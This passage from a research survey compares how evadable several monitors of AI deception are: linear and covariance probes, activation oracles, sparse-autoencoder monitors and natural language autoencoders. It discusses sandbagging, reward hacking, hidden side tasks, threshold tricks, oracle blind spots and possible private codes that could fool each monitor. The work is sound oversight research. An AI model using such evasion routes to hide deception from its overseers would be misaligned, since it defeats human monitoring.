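A detector can learn to combine its readings into one score, so that it doesn't need a separate threshold for each. *Telling FIBS* compared four probes that do this on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's request. All four used activations from six layers. Two used a single token and averaged the results of linear or nonlinear probes fitted separately at each layer. The other two used all the tokens of the final exchange. One was a covariance probe, which measures how features vary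 together across tokens, and the other was a small transformer.

The differences were largest on the agent Kimi K3:

| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | One | 43,000 | 0.89 | 16.4% |
| Nonlinear, averaged over layers | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% |
| Covariance | Final exchange | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% |
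| Transformer | Final exchange | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% |

The covariance probe has half the nonlinear probe's parameters but more than twice its recall, so reading more tokens seems to have helped more than adding capacity. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the training settings using another model. On Kimi K3, a different setting would have raised the nonlinear probe's validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. On the other large agents, all four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another.

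The comparison doesn't show how much harder a detector is to evade when it reads more broadly. A detector that reads six layers at 50 tokens gets 300 activations, but a single learned change could move many of them the same way. A shift at an early layer carries forward through the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and training changes weights that the model applies to every token.

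### Questions that the target model has not met

The developer fixes a linear probe's direction before using it, so training can push a target model's activations away from that direction. An activation oracle can answer a question that nobody had written when the target model was trained. If the model's activations no longer lead the oracle to answer "Yes" to "Is the assistant lying?", they might still reveal something when an auditor asks what the assistant expects the user to find out later. *Activation Oracles* aimed to build decoders that could be used this way, even for questions very unlike those in their training.

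These questions may all depend on the same information, though. If the oracle answers questions about lying, concealment and guilt from the same few directions in an activation, a shift in those directions will affect every answer, including those to questions the auditor hasn't thought of yet. Rewording the questions would not make the oracle use any more of the activation.

*Telling FIBS* gives this objection weak support. Its probes read the target model's activations after a follow-up question, and the researchers tried three, ranging from whether the agent had acted against the user's intent to whether it had worked towards a hidden side task. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but made little difference on models with 9 billion parameters or more, where the change was at most 0.06. However, all three concern roughly the same misbehaviour,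 so they can't show what would happen with less closely related questions.

Different answers wouldn't prove breadth either. An oracle's answer can depend on the order of the options, and variation caused by order isn't evidence about the activation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used both orders for this reason.

A better measurement would compare how each answer responds to changes in the activation. Let *g_q*(*h*) be the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" on question *q*. A small change *δ* alters the gap by approximately:

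∇*g_q*(*h*)·*δ*

The gradient ∇*g_q*(*h*) points in the direction that raises the gap fastest. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for a question about lying and (0.9, 0.1) for one about concealment. A change of (−1, 0) to *h* lowers the gaps by 1 and 0.9, so it affects both answers almost equally. If the gradient for concealment were (0, 1), the same change would not affect the answer about concealment.

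A researcher could compute these gradients for 50 questions on the same deceptive activations and count how many independent directions account for most of their total squared length. If three directions account for 95%, the 50 questions cover little more than three probes would. If the count keeps rising with more questions, the oracle's answers depend on more of the activation. However, gradients only describe the effect of small changes to the activations, and training can change activations by much more.

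A more direct test would split the questions into two sets. The researcher would train the target model to lower the oracle's scores on one set, check that the model still deceives, and then measure recall on both sets at the same false-positive rate. If recall fell equally on both sets, they probably share their directions. If recall stayed high on the questions left out of training, being able to ask new questions would make evasion harder.

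This test should also include a new linear probe, because a developer can fit one after the target model's training has ended, when the model can no longer learn to evade it. The oracle's advantage is that a new question requires no labelled deceptive examples, although the auditor still needs innocent transcripts to set a threshold. If any "Yes" raises the alarm, each extra question adds false alarms, just as an extra probe would.

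### Failures that come from narrow training data

Linear probes often fail on unfamiliar data, which makes them seem easy to evade. More capacity should help if they fail because their decision boundary is linear, but if they were trained on too few kinds of example, a developer could keep the linear probe and train it on more varied data.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. The probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

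A second experiment added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on those four unseen styles in both experiments:

| Training data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

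Most of the 27B probe's recovery came from a change of layer, not from the varied training data. For the second experiment, Kumar moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921. Style training added another 0.062, with the largest gain on sarcasm, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932. The probe was linear throughout, so its linearity did not cause the earlier collapse.

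The probes may have been detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed, and the probes did almost exactly as well on these answers as on real lies. Kumar also leaves open whether the weakness to changes of style is related to the weakness to training against a probe.

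Kumar rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variance reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes given the top five reached 0.91 or more. But a linear probe on five directions combines them into one weighted sum, which is itself a single direction. The result shows that deception doesn't line up with the direction of greatest variance, but a different single direction could still be enough to detect it.

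Testing a probe on a different dataset gives stronger evidence. On the 27B model, the probe fitted to instructed lies scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so it usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Kumar's probes for different datasets evidently point in different directions, unlike many of Natarajan and colleagues' probes. A shift that hides one kind of deception might therefore leave another visible, which would be a reason to ask several different questions.

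The probes could also differ because each learned surface features of its own dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear probe to role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

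The researchers then broke the role-play activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They searched the top 100 for the components that transferred best to each test dataset. They used labelled examples from that dataset to choose the components, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. The search kept an average of 8 to 15 components. AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to what a probe trained on those datasets could reach.

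A useful linear direction existed, but the original role-play probe had learned a different one. Removing some components of the activation improved the probe because those components carried patterns specific to role-play. Neither the role-play probe's largest weights nor those of a probe trained on the test dataset reliably corresponded to the right components.

Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without using the test data. A language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast and rated how well it should generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports, reaching 0.881, but only 25% on sandbagging, reaching 0.662. The study covers one model, one layer and one source of training data, but it suggests that written descriptions can help choose which components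 a linear probe should use, even if the probe then does the monitoring.

### Whether an oracle's broad training helps

Activation oracles have far broader training than any of these probes. *Activation Oracles* found that the full mixture of tasks gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and that the oracles also worked on fine-tuned models without further training. This is some evidence that broad training protects an oracle from ordinary changes in the target model.

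The styled answers specifically trained Kumar's probes not to rely on style, because style varied within both the honest and the deceptive examples. An oracle is trained on many styles, but its training doesn't pair honest and deceptive answers in each of them. Learning to predict neighbouring tokens may even make it more sensitive to style, since the next words in a pirate-style answer depend on that style.

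More varied training data doesn't always help by itself, either. *Telling FIBS* varied the number of families its training examples came from while keeping the total number of examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Adding more examples improved the probes more consistently. Most of the families end with a follow-up question about honesty, so they may differ less in relevant ways than you'd expect from 28 families.

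A researcher could test an oracle on Kumar's styled answers by setting its threshold on plain answers, measuring its recall on the eight styles, and comparing the results with those of linear probes trained with and without style variation. If the oracle matched the probe trained with style variation, it would have learned to ignore style from its general training, without any labelled examples of deception in different styles.

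## Are sparse-autoencoder monitors harder to evade than linear probes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from ordinary text without labelled examples, and some of these features may track deception or test awareness. A monitor built on them could be harder to evade than a linear probe if hiding a property required suppressing many features at once, but easier if small changes to an activation could suppress them.

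An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a list of feature values *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *e*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *d*

Each row of the matrix *E* measures one feature, and each column of *D* is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. The vectors *e* and *d* are constants. Training brings *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most feature values at zero. The function σ produces these zeros. Some SAEs use ReLU for σ, while others use JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, or TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest values. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B, in which about 408 features are active at a time.

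### Two ways to build the monitor

A label-based monitor watches a few features whose labels sound relevant. The labels usually come from a language model that reads the texts on which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. The monitor might flag any activation where a feature labelled "concealing a mistake" is active. With JumpReLU, feature *i* is active when:

*Eᵢ*·*h* + *eᵢ* > *θᵢ*

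This is a linear probe with weights *Eᵢ* and threshold *θᵢ*, except that its weights come from learning to reconstruct activations rather than from labelled examples. Flagging an activation when any of several features is active is the same any-of-*K* rule, so it leaves the same kind of unflagged region. A label-based monitor of this type therefore has no built-in advantage against evasion.

The other kind of monitor trains a probe on the feature values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, first ranked the features by how much their average value differed between positive and negative examples:

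|mean of *zᵢ* over positives − mean of *zᵢ* over negatives|

The SAE monitor was a logistic regression fitted to the top 16 or 128 features. It had the same form as the ReLU-based nonlinear probe described earlier, except that the SAE's training had already fixed the first layer.

That first layer can give a trained SAE probe more capacity than a linear one. In the coding agent's four-point example, an SAE could learn one feature for each point, such as ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Each activation can then be rebuilt from a single active feature. Separate features for "tests failed", "tests passed", "reports a pass" and "reports a failure" would require two active features each time, so training for sparsity favours one feature per point. The sum of the features for the two false reports then separates false reports perfectly from true ones. But using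 one feature per combination soon becomes impractical, since six yes-or-no facts would need 64 features.

### What the features leave out

Both kinds of monitor lose whatever the features fail to capture. For a linear probe with weights *w*, the score splits into a part that the reconstruction keeps and a part that it loses:

*w*·*h* = *w*·*ĥ* + *w*·(*h* − *ĥ*)

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a reward-hacking probe's signal on Qwen3-8B was in the SAE's reconstructions and how much was in the reconstruction error. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the real activations and 1.00 on the reconstructions, so 74% of its signal lay in the error. Removing the 50 features that best explained the probe's score changed 32.7% of its verdicts on the reconstructions but 2.1% on the real activations. This was a side check on one probe and one SAE, so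 it does not establish that 74% is typical. A probe trained on the SAE's features might also recover more than 26% of the signal, because it can weight the features differently from the decoder, but no monitor that reads only the features can recover information they did not capture.

A second loss comes from feature splitting, where an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A label-based monitor using that feature would miss every French example, while a trained probe could add a French feature if its training data included some French. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests a geometric reason for splitting. If a concept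 occupies a curved surface, each feature may cover only a patch of it, and the meaning is clear only when the features are read together.

Labels can also be wrong. One feature in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about researchers and scientific authors. Some features don't recur when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that recurring features were about 4.5 times as likely as the others to have a description that worked perfectly on new text.

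Thresholds cause a third loss, because they make a weak feature indistinguishable from an absent one. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how often this happens in ordinary text. They recorded which features were active on a noun such as "shovel", then put compatible adjectives such as "yellow" before it. Typically 20 to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and adding more adjectives increased the loss. Among the lost features that had been active earlier in the model, about 80% had values close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. A linear probe could still use a weak positive value that the SAE had set to zero.

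One explanation is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption behaved similarly. TopK can also cause loss because it keeps only the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 2 and three features have values of 3, 2 and 1.9, the third becomes zero. A deception feature could therefore disappear when the text introduces an unrelated topic, even if the activation points just as strongly towards deception as before.

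Thresholds also limit the false-positive rates at which the monitors can be compared. Suppose a deception feature is active in 30% of deceptive cases and 0.2% of innocent ones. A developer willing to accept 1% false positives can't lower the monitor's threshold to catch more deception, because the feature's value is zero in every remaining case. Reading the value before σ would fix this, but the monitor would then be an ordinary linear probe in the feature's direction.

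### Accuracy against ordinary probes

These losses show up in tests without any evasion. Kantamneni and colleagues compared trained SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on 113 classification datasets. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test results. An SAE probe was the best on validation data for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

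Most of the apparent advantage of SAE probes that read every token came from reading more tokens than the ordinary probes did. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets in that comparison. When SAE probes could read every token and ordinary probes still read only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers also let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to weigh.

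The researchers also tested whether human-readable features generalise better, using eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for example in language or wording. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Removing features with irrelevant labels improved AUROC by only 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) similarly found that SAE features used to classify malicious prompts can pick up dataset-specific shortcuts.

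SAE features did have an advantage when labels were wrong. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it did not match a dataset's labels were mislabelled. On those sentences, it was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The SAE learned the feature without labels, so the labelling errors did not affect it.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on synthetic activations, where the correct features are known. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE, so noisy language-model datasets aren't the only cause of the gap. However, the benchmark set each linear probe's threshold to maximise F1, so the probes and the SAE may have had different false-positive rates. Kantamneni and colleagues' AUROC scores don't compare the methods at a fixed false-positive rate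 either.

Tyagi and Heimersheim reported recall at a fixed 1% false-positive rate for linear, SAE and other probes on spam and dishonest answers. With only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the average recall of the five best probes by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. These averages combine several kinds of probe, so they can't be used to compare SAE probes with linear ones. SAE probes benefited more from synthetic examples than linear probes did. They kept improving when the researchers generated 10 or 20 times as many positives as they had started with, while the linear probes' gains tapered off.

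Kantamneni et al. and Tyagi and Heimersheim both found that SAEs with more active features made better probes. Sparsity seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, which might be worthwhile if it made evasion harder.

### Does sparsity protect a detector?

The clearest mathematical case for sparsity comes from image classification. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that read an image *x* through its principal components. In ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), each component uses every entry of the input. In sparse PCA, it uses only a few. If *W* holds the components and a linear classifier gives them weights *u*, the score is:

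*u*·*Wx* + *b*

A change *δ* to the input changes the score by (*Wᵀu*)·*δ*. If no entry of *δ* is larger than *ε*, the score can change by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute values in *Wᵀu*, written ‖*Wᵀu*‖₁. An input whose score is a distance *m* from the threshold therefore keeps its verdict as long as:

*ε* < *m* / ‖*Wᵀu*‖₁

This certificate bounds the largest change to any single entry, known as the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose *m* is 1 and the classifier uses one component of length 1. If the component spreads its weight equally over 100 entries, each weight is 0.1 and they sum to 10, so the verdict holds for changes of up to 0.1 per entry. If it spreads its weight equally over only four entries, each weight is 0.5 and they sum to 2, so the limit rises to 0.5.

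A second certificate bounds the overall length of the change, the ℓ2 norm, by *m* / ‖*Wᵀu*‖₂, which is again the distance formula for a linear probe. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity improves this bound too, but their definition of sparse PCA gives every component a length of 1. In the example, the safe distance is therefore 1 with either component, and sparsity doesn't improve the bound.

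In their experiments, classifiers using sparse PCA were more robust under both norms. On handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. The classifiers were small nonlinear networks, so the exact certificates didn't apply to them.

The result need not carry over to SAEs, because they are sparse in a different sense. Each component in sparse PCA depends on few entries of the input, whereas an SAE has few features active at once, but each may depend on every entry of the activation. If a feature has length 1 and equal weights on 4,096 entries, its weights sum to 64, so with a margin of 1 the safe change per entry is only about 0.016. The ℓ∞ norm is also less meaningful for activations than for pixels, since individual entries of an activation seldom correspond to concepts.

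An SAE's thresholds can also let a small change to the activation have a large effect on a probe's score. Suppose a trained probe gives a weight of 0.2 to each of 20 features, all with values of 1.05 and a JumpReLU threshold of 1. Lowering each value by slightly more than 0.05 switches off all 20 features and reduces the probe's score by 4.2. If the features' encoder rows are perpendicular and have length 1, this requires changing the activation by only about 0.22. A linear probe that gave the same weights to the values before thresholding would lose only about 0.2 from its score. If many of the features a probe relies on are close to their thresholds, sparsity makes evasion easier.

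An SAE might also help by showing which features the target model depends on. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe changed the model's answer in 6.1% of cases. Removing 16 features that both aligned with the probe and influenced the answer changed it in 12.1%, although it moved the probe's reading less. A monitor that relied on the second group might be harder to evade, because removing those features would more often change the model's behaviour too. But the target model's weights were fixed, as in the *LEACE* experiment, so training might still produce a model that evades such a monitor.

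### How small changes to the text affect SAE features

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on inputs altered to change their readings. They compared the *k* most active features before and after each change:

overlap = (number of features in both top-*k* sets) / *k*

If 70 of the 100 most active features stay the same, the overlap is 0.7. The tests covered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama-3-8B with a TopK SAE. The texts included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews, and each altered version differed from the original by one token.

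Deliberately chosen changes reduced the overlap to roughly 20 to 30%. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features selected for that test, including some with clear, consistent labels. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym left an overlap of 66 to 73% and never switched the selected features on or off. A feature that looks stable under ordinary rewording can therefore still fail on a deliberately chosen input.

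Li and colleagues then checked whether the target model's own activations had changed. They trained linear probes to recognise the general subject or tone of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. On the altered texts, the probes' miss rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The activations had therefore kept the information these probes use, though they may have moved in other directions. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that altering the texts barely affected the underlying activations.

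This doesn't show that SAE monitors are easier to evade than linear probes. The study altered inputs to change the SAE's features, but not to mislead the linear probes. The SAE measure was also stricter, because overlap falls whenever any of the most active features change, including those for incidental details, while each probe only had to preserve one broad distinction. A probe trained on many SAE features might still have recognised harmful requests after half of those features changed. The study didn't compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so its results are strongest against label-based monitors that depend on a few particular features.

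An SAE monitor has a further disadvantage if the target model changes during training. A developer can refit the weights of a trained SAE probe with little compute, but the features stay fixed unless the developer also retrains the SAE. If training moves a property into the SAE's reconstruction error, new weights on the old features can't recover it. A linear probe refitted on the whole activation could still find the property if it remained linearly readable.

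## What can fail in a decoder that writes text but not in a linear probe?

SAE monitors can miss a property because their features leave out part of the activation. A language decoder receives everything except the activation's length, which is removed when the software rescales the activation and inserts it into the decoder's prompt. But the decoder has more steps where information can be lost. Its layers combine the activation with the rest of the prompt, its output layer turns the result into words, and a person or another model judges those words.

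A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. If it misses a deceptive activation, the score was too low, and a developer can see by how much. A decoder's miss is harder to trace because the decoder's layers may not register the deception, its text may not mention it, or the judge reading the text may not recognise the mention. Suppose the layers register deception in 95 of 100 deceptive activations, the text mentions it in 60 of those 95, and the judge recognises 54 of the 60 mentions. The monitor then catches 54% of the deceptive activations, even though the decoder's layers registered deception in 95%.

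Rescaling activations to a fixed length can weaken a signal before the decoder's layers process it. Suppose deception contributes 1 unit along one direction and the text's topic contributes 3 units along a perpendicular one. The activation's length is √10, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the deception component to about 0.32. If the topic contributes 10 units instead, the deception component falls to about 0.10. A linear probe applied to the original activation along the deception direction would score 1 in both cases, but a probe fitted to rescaled activations would have the same problem as the decoder. A model might be able to evade the decoder this way, though the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would learn to.

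A short description can also leave things out. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between a secret-keeping model's activation and the original model's. In three of the four models they tested, the NLA seldom mentioned hints or secrecy at token positions where it often named the secret word. The researchers suggest that a dominant concept crowds out others when the description is short.

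The judge that reads the descriptions can also make mistakes. In the same study, NLA descriptions of models fine-tuned on bad advice usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. An auditing agent treated the recurring genre and format labels as the main finding, and its hypotheses rarely included the misbehaviour. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error in a set of attacks on models guarding an access code. The judge marked 68 to 86% of descriptions as relevant to the threat, partly because it counted descriptions of a model just guarding its code. Both errors were observed, but no target model had learned to cause them.

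### Oracles that learn not to name a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives the clearest evidence that a decoder can receive information and fail to write it. The researchers fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Half the models were cooperative and gave clues without stating the word, while the other half were strict and refused attempts to extract it. Half of each group trained only on this game, and the other half trained on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

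The researchers then trained three types of activation oracle with the same questions and settings, varying only the model that supplied the activations. The base oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. An "own" oracle trained on activations from a model with the same secret word as the model under test, and a "cross" oracle trained on activations from a model with a different secret word. For a test model hiding "moon", the own oracle used a "moon" model, and a cross oracle might have used a "leaf" model.

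Each test model responded to five kinds of prompt, including requests for a clue, direct demands for the word and unrelated requests. The oracles received layer-18 activations from the responses and had to name the word. The table shows the results for cooperative models trained only on the game, averaged over words and prompts:

| Oracle | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
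| Base | 94% | 99% |
| Cross | 71% | 86% |
| Own | 35% | 51% |

The own oracle did worst by a wide margin, though it should have had an advantage because it had trained on the most similar activations. Every oracle did worse on strict models, and the gaps between oracles were smaller, but own oracles still didn't reliably beat cross oracles.

The failure was specific to the secret word of the model the oracle was trained on. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a lower probability than it gave most other secret words when those were correct. The researchers also trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On those models' activations, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A general loss of ability would have lowered the probability of both words.

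The word had also not disappeared inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 identified which of the five words the target was hiding far more often than the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers passed the same activations through the oracle's output layer, the correct word often ranked poorly. They compared the ranks in own and base oracles at each layer:

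Δ = log₁₀(rank in own oracle / rank in base oracle)

If the base oracle ranks "moon" 2nd and the own oracle ranks it 200th, Δ is 2. Δ stayed small in the early layers, began to rise around the middle and grew sharply towards the output.

The probe result alone could be misleading. When the researchers probed the target models directly, activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and test data, so those probes could have learned to recognise the model rather than the word. The probe inside the oracle may have the same weakness. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the correct word's probability most, and most consistently, while removing it from the early layers didn't help. Information about the word must therefore have been reaching the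 oracle, and the fine-tuning in those middle layers helped keep it out of the answer.

### Why training on the suspect model can backfire

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might naturally train an oracle on that model. The study doesn't establish why this backfires, but the training data suggest an explanation. Write an activation from the "moon" model as:

*h* = *x* + *m*

Here *x* depends on the text, and *m* is a trace of the secret that is present whatever the text is about. The oracle is trained on questions about things like neighbouring words, sentiment and system prompts. The correct answers depend on *x* and rarely include "moon". Whenever *m* makes the oracle more likely to write "moon", the oracle's loss rises, so training weakens the connection between *m* and the word. If models trained on the same game share part of *m*, this would also explain why cross oracles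 did somewhat worse than the base oracle.

A linear probe fitted only to the "moon" model's activations would not detect *m* either. For example, a sentiment probe might subtract the average activation for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, which gives (*x*₊ + *m*) − (*x*₋ + *m*), and *m* cancels. Nobody would expect a sentiment probe to reveal a secret word, but an oracle is supposed to answer questions outside its training. A probe for "moon" would need examples from models without that secret, and comparing their activations with the "moon" model's would expose *m*.

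Refitting can therefore help a probe but harm an oracle. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitting the probes worked because each update used labelled harmful and benign completions from the current model. The oracles here were trained on a changed model without examples that rewarded them for reporting the change.

The decoder's blind spot has been demonstrated in one 8-billion-parameter model with five artificial secrets. That a model could evade the decoder this way is still conjecture, because none of the secret-keeping models had trained against an oracle. But if a hidden goal left a similar constant trace, a developer could create the blind spot by trying to keep the oracle up to date. Running the base oracle alongside the updated one would be a sensible precaution.

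### Descriptions that identify without discriminating

Nobody can directly check an NLA's description against what the activation encodes, so Anthropic judges the description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests whether the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, which it can do while being wrong about what the activation represents.

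*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* turned this distinction into an experiment on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It scored a description *c* of an activation *h* by passing the description through the reconstructor and measuring the cosine between the result and the real activation:

*s*(*c*, *h*) = cos(AR(*c*), *h*)

Identification requires the true description to score higher than a description of some other activation. Discrimination requires the true description to score higher than a description of the same activation that contains a false claim. In one example, from a conversation about trademark compliance, the only change in the false description was from "trademark" to "copyright".

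To test identification, the study compared each of 40 descriptions with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. To test discrimination, it used rivals written by another language model and kept only those that a judge confirmed had changed the meaning. Against rivals with one false claim, the true description won 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations (standard error 6.7 percentage points, 95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with guessing. The false descriptions were matched to their own activation among 40 candidates almost as often as the originals, 94.9% of the time compared with 95.0%.

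The geometry explains how this can happen. The reconstructor's output typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the output by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface, Pythagoras gives a new error of:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

A false claim therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the study's measurement. Substituting another conversation's description adds almost 24 degrees. Even a light rewording that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, which is more than a false claim adds when the wording otherwise stays the same.

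The decoder's training loss compares each reconstruction with one activation and includes no false alternative. A correct claim lowers the loss only as far as it improves the reconstruction. A linear probe trained with logistic regression lowers its loss by scoring deceptive examples above honest ones, so it is trained to tell them apart. If its training pairs differ only in whether an agent's report is true, the probe has to use that difference.

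Other experiments also suggest that training for reconstruction doesn't favor true descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Zhang and Turner started one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.68 and 0.70, but a judge found 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for revealing the reasoning behind mathematical answers. They suggest that training replaces information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more.

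The study behind the 60.2% figure assumed that the NLA's original description was true, but NLAs often invent details. If "trademark" was already wrong, neither description should have scored higher. The false rivals also changed only facts about the conversation, which anyone with the transcript could check. The study didn't test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which might be easier or harder to tell apart from false ones. The cosine may also be a poor way to extract the signal. A small trained probe on the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from ones with superficial edits 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine, but that probe hasn't been tested on the false rivals.

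This NLA discriminated poorly in testing, though the result has a wide margin of error. To evade it this way, a target model would need activations that lead the NLA to describe the task correctly but get the deceptive part wrong. For example, an NLA could write "an agent reporting that its tests passed" whether the report was honest or false, and lose little reconstruction accuracy. Nobody has shown that training a target model would produce this result.

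Šekrst and Geld apply a similar objection to unspoken test awareness. Making prompts more realistic and pushing activations towards test awareness both changed the NLA's reports as expected. This shows that the activation encodes some difference between tests and ordinary use, but it could represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested. A probe trained on tests and ordinary conversations would have the same ambiguity, but the ambiguity is easier to overlook in the NLA's output because the text describes a belief in plain English.

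### A private code between the two halves

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so the verbalizer's text could come to carry meanings that human readers don't recognize. If the verbalizer wrote "a calm blue sky" whenever an activation encoded deception, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild deceptive activations from that phrase, and a monitor reading it would miss the deception. The reconstruction loss alone doesn't discourage such a code, though the initial training on ordinary summaries and the penalty for drifting from that style do.

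*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested for a code between the paired models by having an outside language model rewrite 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. This should have broken any code that depended on particular words. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description, and the rewritten descriptions identified their activations as often as the originals.

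Shuffling a description's words caused more damage, 15.2%. The study attributes this to a convention about word order, but ordinary English also depends on word order, so the result isn't good evidence of a code. However, about 5% of rewrites moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to another conversation's, and reading the text didn't reveal which ones would. The rewriting model also shared its pretraining with the NLA, so the two may have had some conventions in common.

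So far, a private code is only a conjectured way for the decoder to fail. The control showed no sign of a substantial code in this NLA. A code also can't easily explain the poor discrimination, because at least 96% of each false rival consisted of the verbalizer's own words. The control would be worth repeating on any NLA that continues to train alongside its target model, since a code would have more opportunity to develop.

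### Plausible guesses

A language decoder has learned which words usually follow others, and it can use this knowledge to fill gaps in what it recovers from an activation. In terms of probability:

odds of a wrong answer = odds before reading the activation × strength of the activation's evidence

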